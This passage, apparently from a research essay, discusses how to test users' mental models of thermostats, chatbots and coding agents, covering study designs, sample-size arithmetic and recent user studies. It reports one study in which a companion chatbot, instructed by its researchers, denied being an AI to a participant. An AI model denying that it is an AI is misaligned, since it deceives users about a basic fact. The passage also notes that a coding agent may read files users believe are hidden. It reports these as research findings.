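If the ten households are the independent units instead, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. So a quarter of users could have the wrong idea, and a study like this might still find none of them.

If interviews reveal only 70% of wrong theories, for example, the limit rises further, from 15% to about 22% (0.153 ÷ 0.7). The calculation covers only users who resemble the participants, nearly all of whom had been to college or university, so it can't be extended to the social housing tenants whom the researchers had hoped to recruit.

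Luck could also explain some of the difference from SmartThermo, where several people believed in the time-of-day theory. If one user in five tends to form that theory, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of ten households will form it.

### A two-week experiment

Researchers could separate the effects of use, explanation and teaching by giving four groups the same learning thermostat for two weeks. They would assign households at random and test one adult from each:

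| Group | What the thermostat displays | Lesson on day 0 | Compare its scores with | To find the effect of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Temperature, price and controls | Unrelated | Its own on day 0 | Use |
| Placebic | Also "The target is 17 because the system calculated 17." | Unrelated | No explanation | Having something to read |
| Real | Also "The target is 17 because energy costs 20p and you accept a cooler room at that price." | Unrelated | Placebic | The information |
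| Real plus lesson | The same as the real group | How the thermostat decides | Real | Teaching |

The unrelated lesson, perhaps on how radiators work, gives everybody the same time with a researcher, which the AuPair study did not.

Everyone would take a test on day 0, after seeing the controls but before any lesson, then again on day 14 and about six weeks later. The last test matters because by then the novelty will have worn off, the researchers will have stopped calling, and people may have forgotten the lesson. Some questions should cover situations the lesson didn't, such as what the thermostat will do at six on an evening when energy is unusually cheap. Someone who thinks it follows the clock will expect the usual temperature.

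It could also be worth copying PLANT's planned failure on one evening of the second week in each household, so that everybody has a reason to wonder about the system at least once. Otherwise, only some households would see it do something puzzling.

If people learn from a system that explains itself, the real group's scores should rise over the two weeks and approach the taught group's. If understanding has to be taught, the taught group should be ahead on day 14 and still ahead six weeks later. If most people don't need to understand the system, the scores could follow any pattern, but people who score higher should be no more comfortable and waste no less energy. The researchers would therefore have to record comfort and wasted energy too.

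The design lacks two comparison groups. People may score better the second time just because they have seen such a test before, and a few households that take the tests without getting a thermostat would show how much this matters. No group gets a lesson without explanations, so the experiment couldn't show whether a lesson works by itself.

At the rate Squid's households made adjustments, they would make about 21 in two weeks, or about four for each of the system's five lines, which is barely enough for a line to adapt. If Squid had only one line, all 21 would go into it. Two weeks would then be enough to see whether people learn what the system does every day, but too short to see what they make of the first warm week of spring.

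### The number of people it would need

A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, meaning a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. If scores on a 20-question test typically vary by about four questions from the average, a medium effect is two questions. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² = 62.7.

The 1.96 comes from allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The exact calculation for a standard comparison of two averages gives 64 people per group, so four groups would need 256. If one in five drops out, the researchers have to start with 320.

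Comparing several pairs of groups makes a false positive more likely, and correcting for three comparisons raises the number of people needed to about 85 per group. Adjusting for each person's day 0 score can lower it. If those scores correlate at .5 with the later ones, the researchers need only three quarters as many people, which is again about 64 per group.

The existing studies were much smaller. Tullio's office study had four people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of more than two standard deviations. With groups of 30 and 32, AuPair could reliably detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. PLANT's two groups, of 46 and 36 people, differed in trust by about 0.3 standard deviations on the fifth day. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 185 people in each group.

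### What small interview studies can do

An experiment with 256 households would be expensive. The researchers also couldn't write its test without the small studies, because they would need interviews to learn which wrong theories to include, such as the belief that managers chose the color of their screens by hand.

Small samples are also fairly good at turning up common mistakes. The table shows the chance that at least one participant holds a wrong theory, depending on how widespread it is:

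| Share of users who hold it | With 10 people | With 18 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 65% | 85% |
| 20% | 89% | 98% |

A single person can be enough to disprove an assumption about all users. If a designer assumes that anybody who sees the words "keyboard activity" on a screen will realize that a computer is making the decision, one office worker who saw such inputs and concluded that it wasn't proves the designer wrong. Whether she is one in eight or one in 800 doesn't matter until somebody has to decide how much to spend on helping people like her.

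Peters and Carman acknowledge that working with fewer people can give researchers a closer view of their experiences, and that a very large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. They criticize qualitative researchers for not saying how they decided when to stop collecting data. A common criterion is saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up nothing new. Squid's researchers judged afterwards that they had more or less reached it. Saturation is a good reason to think that a study has found most of the ideas people in a group like this have, but it doesn't show how many people hold each idea, or whether they got it from the display, the lesson or the weeks of use.

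Interviewing everyone in the large experiment would be impractical. Squid's two main interviews together averaged 112 minutes per household, so interviewing 256 households at that length would take almost 480 hours. Interviewing ten people from each group would take about 75 hours. If those interviews came after the last test, they couldn't affect anyone's score.

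## What counts as understanding a chatbot or an agent

Researchers would need an answer key to mark the tests in that experiment. They can write one for a thermostat that follows a single straight line. The researchers in the 2007 office study got an answer key by freezing the managers' models. People who study a commercial chatbot usually can't freeze it, and even a frozen chatbot would have no short rule to compare with users' accounts.

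### Why the answer key keeps changing

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Its behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and even its developers couldn't reduce them to a formula like Squid's. It usually picks its words partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Companies also replace the model from time to time, sometimes without changing the product's name. *From Use to Oversight* argues that AI writing tools change so quickly that it is hard to say what a "correct" or "complete" mental model of one would be.

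These changes also make it hard to tell what people have learned. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants brought ChatGPT a wider range of topics over time, and more sensitive ones. Health topics were 33% more common with GPT-4o than with a much earlier model, and mental health topics were 19% more common. People may have grown more comfortable with the chatbot, or the newer model may have given better answers about health, but the conversations alone can't show which.

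Many chatbots also store notes about each user. If Ana's chatbot has a note that she likes brief replies, the statement "it keeps its answers short" may be true of her chatbot but not of Ben's. Researchers would then need a separate answer key for each user.

A system can adapt to what its user believes about it. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that people had conflicting mental models of conversational systems that look up information, and that they got better results when their models were valid. The researchers then adapted the system's behavior to fit people's mental models, which made the conversations more efficient and successful. This is a sensible way to help users, but it complicates the idea of soundness. If Carl's thermostat started copying the neighbors because he expected it to, his mental model would become sound without his learning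 anything.

Researchers can't rely on a chatbot's own explanations to check whether a user understands it. The chatbot produces an explanation of its answer the same way it produces other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer. A plausible reason may have played no part in producing the answer, so a user can understand the explanation and repeat it accurately without understanding the system.

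Developers can also instruct a chatbot to misdescribe itself. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), the researchers built a companion called Day and instructed it to present itself as human. When a participant asked how it could eat pizza if it was an AI, Day denied being an AI. This shows that users can't rely on what a chatbot says about itself, even for a basic fact. It isn't evidence about how well chatbots report their own reasoning, because the reply came from Day's instructions.

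### Questions that still have answers

Researchers can still test what people know about the system around the model, including what it can see and do, where it fails and what happens to their data. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, gives an example involving a coding agent, a program that reads and edits files and runs commands for its user. Programmers often keep a file called .gitignore, which lists the files that Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, should leave out of a project's history. These often include files containing passwords. A user may wrongly believe that the agent can't read the listed files, and so accidentally let it send confidential data to the company that runs the model.

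This is a mistake about what information the system can sense, which was the first thing Tullio and colleagues asked office workers about. A researcher can also easily check the right answer by putting an invented password in a listed file and asking the agent for it. She would have to repeat the check for each agent and version, since an agent might skip such files when it searches a project but open one when the user names it.

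The table gives some made-up questions of this kind.

| What the question tests | Example | How a researcher could find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can see | "Can the agent read a file listed in .gitignore?" | Put an invented password in one and ask for it |
| What it can do | "Can it send an email without asking you first?" | Try it with a test account |
| Where it fails | "How often will it add up this column correctly?" | Run the request many times |
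| What happens to data | "Does the company keep a chat after you delete it?" | Read the company's policy and hope it is accurate |

Questions about failure need more care than they did for a thermostat, because a chatbot may get the same request right one minute and wrong the next. Suppose it adds up a column correctly 70% of the time, and a user knows this. If a researcher runs the request once and marks the user's prediction right or wrong, the user will predict success and lose the mark three times in ten. It would be fairer to ask for a percentage and compare it with the results of many runs. But the result is itself an estimate. After 14 successes in 20 runs, the usual margin of error is

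1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) = 0.20,

so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With 200 runs, the margin shrinks to about 6 percentage points.

Questions about what a chatbot does with data are the hardest to check from outside. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) identifies four mental models from interviews with 21 people about chatbots that connect to other services. Some, such as Google's Gemini, work with their maker's own products, while others, such as ChatGPT, connect to other companies' services. Participants had simpler and more consistent ideas about the chatbots that connect to other companies, and trusted those chatbots more. That trust may be misplaced, because a simple mental model can leave out some of the companies that receive the data.

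People can complete tasks with an agent without understanding it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people thought aloud while using Operator and Manus, two commercial agents that carry out tasks on a computer. They generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had designed to be simple. But they also had recurring problems, which included agents whose capabilities didn't match people's mental models and agents that relied on people's trust without first giving them a reason for it. A study that measured only task completion would have missed both problems.

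### What users of an agentic chatbot knew

In *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), Brachman and colleagues asked what people knew, and wanted to know, about a chatbot that takes some initiative in finding information. The 24 participants worked for a large international technology company and used the chatbot to search for information. Seventeen described it in terms of search, and only nine mentioned ideas such as large language models. The blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) summarizes the results.

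The nine may not have understood it better, since someone who says "large language model" may know only the name. Saying that the chatbot looks things up and then writes an answer at least identifies its main steps. The participants' judgments of accuracy are more worrying, because many relied on simple signs such as the length of an answer instead of the credibility of its sources, and people were highly confident in wrong answers. The participants worked at a technology company, so the general public would probably not have done much better.

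Sixteen of the 24 participants wanted more detail about the system's logic, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details that the chatbot provided. The gap between asking for explanations and reading them was smaller here. Participants also wanted to know how the chatbot found and ranked its sources. According to the summary, such a system should distinguish the sources it checked from the ones it used in its answer. A user who thinks every listed source supports the answer will trust it too much. The distinction would also make a good test question, because researchers could mark users' responses against the system's logs.

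### What the writing assistant's users were tested on

*From Use to Oversight*, published in April 2026, could compare participants' understanding of a writing assistant with how it actually worked, because the researchers had modified the assistant themselves. Pressing Tab sent the participant's draft to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old model by then, which returned 15 suggestions. The assistant removed duplicates and blocked content, then displayed five of the remaining suggestions at random. Participants could also type instructions in a separate box.

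The test after the training videos had seven questions, and the three that only the longer video covered asked:

- whether the assistant filters and trims the model's suggestions before showing them
- whether it suggests a likely continuation of the last sentence
- whether it sends the instructions to a different model from the draft (it doesn't)

Two of the three were about the software around the model, and the other described the model in a single phrase. So when the researchers say that the longer video gave people a structural model, they mostly mean that people knew which text went into the model and what happened to the suggestions it produced. Nine minutes was probably too short to teach more.

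The taught group made moderately more mistakes in their letters, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. The evidence that they accepted more faulty suggestions is weaker, because the difference was significant per word of their letters but not as a share of all the suggestions they accepted (p = .084). The researchers treated both comparisons as exploratory and didn't adjust them for the number of tests.

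A question about failure would have matched the task better: "About how many of the five suggestions contain a mistake?" Two did, and someone who knew this would have had more reason to reread each suggestion before accepting it.

Even knowledge of a plain fact can be hard to test. In one of the other four questions, participants had to say whether it was true that the assistant "does not rely on AI". The group that had watched the longer video did worse on this, though later interviews confirmed that everyone knew it was an AI system. The researchers suspect that people overlooked the word "not".

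It was also hard to find people who didn't already have a theory of such tools. The researchers wanted volunteers who were used to writing cover letters and working in English but knew little about AI writing assistants, and only 72 of 295 qualified. That proportion will probably fall as more people use these tools, which will make it harder to measure what a lesson adds.

In interviews, both groups attributed their sense of control to being able to ask for suggestions when they wanted them, and to edit or reject them. The researchers conclude that designers of writing tools may do more for users' control by improving these features than by teaching people how the tool works. This supports the view that most people don't need a structural model, at least for tools whose mistakes are visible on the page. The coding agent's user is in a different position, because her screen may not show that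 a password has left her computer.

### What the long chatbot studies measured

Researchers ran several studies in 2025 and 2026 in which people used chatbots for days or weeks. They mostly measured how users felt about the chatbot and behaved toward it.

The largest study was *Tailored to you*, published in September 2026, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot that started afresh each day, one that had summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that had a profile based on a survey they had filled in. Ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by 0.14 points per session on an 11-point scale, or a little over half a point from the first day to the last.

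The rise was about the same for all three chatbots, including the one that kept nothing from day to day and so can't have improved by getting to know people. Its users may have learned to get more out of it, grown used to it, or found the later topics easier, since everyone discussed a new topic each day. A test of what people knew about the chatbot could have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't include one. Their questionnaires covered closeness, usefulness, willingness to follow advice, regret, creepiness and much else, but not how the chatbot worked or what it could remember.

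At the end of the study, participants rated statements such as "The AI assistant seemed to know me well". Those with a personalized chatbot gave ratings 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale, so they had noticed the personalization. But they could have noticed it without knowing whether the information came from the survey, from earlier conversations or from what they had said five minutes before. The question "Can this chatbot see what you told it yesterday?" would have tested part of that knowledge, because it had a known answer for every participant.

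The researchers also tested whether people would catch bad suggestions. Participants listed uses for a paperclip with help from an assistant that sometimes suggested physically impossible ones. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible ideas. Participants did the task only once, on the last day, so the result can't show whether five days of practice had made them more careful.

In some of this research, "understanding" means the chatbot's understanding of the person. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used a companion called PAIR for 14 days. They completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day each, and rated PAIR's guidance as more helpful over time. The researchers compared PAIR's estimates of participants' emotions with what participants reported, and found that the accuracy of the estimates had little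 to do with how well understood participants felt. Participants felt understood when PAIR asked about their circumstances and acknowledged their feelings.

PAIR also sometimes failed to retain corrections. It would have been useful to test whether users knew this, because a person who expects a correction to last will treat a repeated mistake differently from someone who knows that it may not.

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), 24 university students talked to a conversational agent in ten daily sessions. After each session, they rated how familiar the agent felt, how comfortable they were confiding in it, how well it seemed to remember them, how good the conversation was and how much they enjoyed it. Rating how well an agent seems to remember measures felt understanding, and a separate question would be needed to find out whether people knew what the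 agent had stored.

Even the term "mental model" can mean something else in these studies. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, use it for the traits people see in a chatbot, such as how human it seems and how far it can think and plan. They surveyed 303 people who had AI companions, then invited 110 of them to talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. About three quarters stayed to the end. From the third week, people's views of the new chatbot moved closer to their views of their own companions. They seem to have applied their view of one system to another. The study had no correct answers to check these views against, but the same habit could easily mislead someone who switches between two coding agents with different access to her files.

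### An exit interview that revealed the instructions

Yun, Taranova and Wang came closest to checking people's theories against the system. Their 22 participants each talked to the chatbot Day for around three and a half hours in total, spread over about 26 days on average. Before every session, one language model read the whole chat history and wrote goals for the conversation, a set of memories and a profile of the person. A second model then used these notes to chat. Day also had one of two general strategies. It either pursued a subject in depth or acted "bored" and changed it. The researchers switched the strategy on fixed dates, and 18 participants experienced both.

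The exit interview had three stages:

1. Participants spent 20 minutes going through their own conversations and explaining what stood out, before anyone had told them how Day worked.
2. They spent about ten minutes reading excerpts from other people's conversations, which led many to suspect that behavior they had taken as personal was part of a pattern.
3. The researchers showed them Day's profile of them, its memories, its strategies and its goals.

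The order is clever because it records people's own theories before the answers can influence them. It would also have let the researchers score those theories, for instance by counting how many of the 18 noticed the change of strategy and how many attributed it to new instructions rather than to something they had said. But Yun and colleagues were studying who seemed to be in control of the conversation, so they analyzed the interviews for that.

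Their results still give some idea of how people investigate a chatbot. Half of the participants deliberately tested Day. One checked whether it remembered things. Another invented a story about Spider-Man as a Confederate president, then went back to normal conversation to see whether Day would mention it. After seeing the notes, some people felt more in control and others were disenchanted. Twelve wanted to give Day their own instructions, such as not to change the subject until they were ready.

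Even Day's written goals were only a partial standard for checking users' understanding. They show the second model's instructions, but not how closely it followed them or why it produced a particular reply.

### Making long studies easier to run

*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, a 2025 workshop, was meant to make deployments like these less laborious. Its lead organizer, Tao Long, had also led the three-week study of an AI writing workflow. Participants were to spend a day designing a study plan, sketching a prototype, and deciding what data it should log and when. The organizers planned to publish an annotated collection of long-running studies, guidelines for beginners and templates for study plans afterwards, and to start work on a shared toolkit.

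The shared tools would save researchers a good deal of time, but the plans don't include a common set of questions for testing what users have understood. The organizers recognize that both the person and the AI system change during such studies, and they ask how researchers should handle this. The tools could help by recording the model version, instructions and stored memories at every session. Researchers could then work out later what the right answers had been on a given day, and check some of them if the company still offered that version.

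### A new idea or new questions

Some of this research suggests that the idea of a mental model needs to be replaced, or at least revised. Researchers use the term for knowledge of inputs, for perceived personality and for beliefs about where data goes. Sanchez and colleagues add that many use it interchangeably with "folk theories", meaning people's informal explanations of a technology. A chatbot's behavior also depends partly on what its user does. Yun and colleagues describe control over a conversation as something the person and the chatbot build turn by turn, so a mental model of the chatbot alone may leave out the user's part in the conversation.

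*From Use to Oversight* recommends treating mental models as something people keep revising through use, rather than as the result of a lesson. Systems could support this by giving short explanations when people need them and showing how uncertain an output is. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) goes further, proposing that a language model should build a representation of what the user knows and use it to help the user understand the model over the course of a conversation, much as a good human teacher would. A researcher would still need an independent way to check the explanations, because an explanation can be well adapted to the user and still be wrong.

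One argument for keeping the concept of a mental model is that its definition doesn't require a system to be simple or to stay the same. People have useful mental models of their colleagues, who also change. The belief that .gitignore hides files from an agent is the kind of mental model that Tullio and colleagues studied. It is a claim about an input, it leads to particular actions, and a researcher can show that it is false. The 2025 study of conversational search systems found that valid mental models led to better results, which suggests that the concept still applies.

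Sanchez and colleagues leave open what counts as understanding a chatbot or an agent. Their workshop will cover whether researchers can compare results from different methods, and which methods suit current AI systems. It will also cover what distinguishes a mental model from related ideas, how to capture one that keeps changing, and whether designers could get the same insights in another way. In one exercise, participants will try to draw out each other's mental models of either a coding agent or an image generator.

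New questions seem to be enough to test what users understand about access, failures and data. But nobody can yet write a full answer key for the inside of the language model, so a structural model of a chatbot has to mean knowing the arrangement around the language model, including what text it receives, what it has stored and what it may do without asking. Any score for soundness also needs a date and a version. A user who learned in March that her agent couldn't open her email may be wrong by June, so a good test would also include a question about how she would check this.
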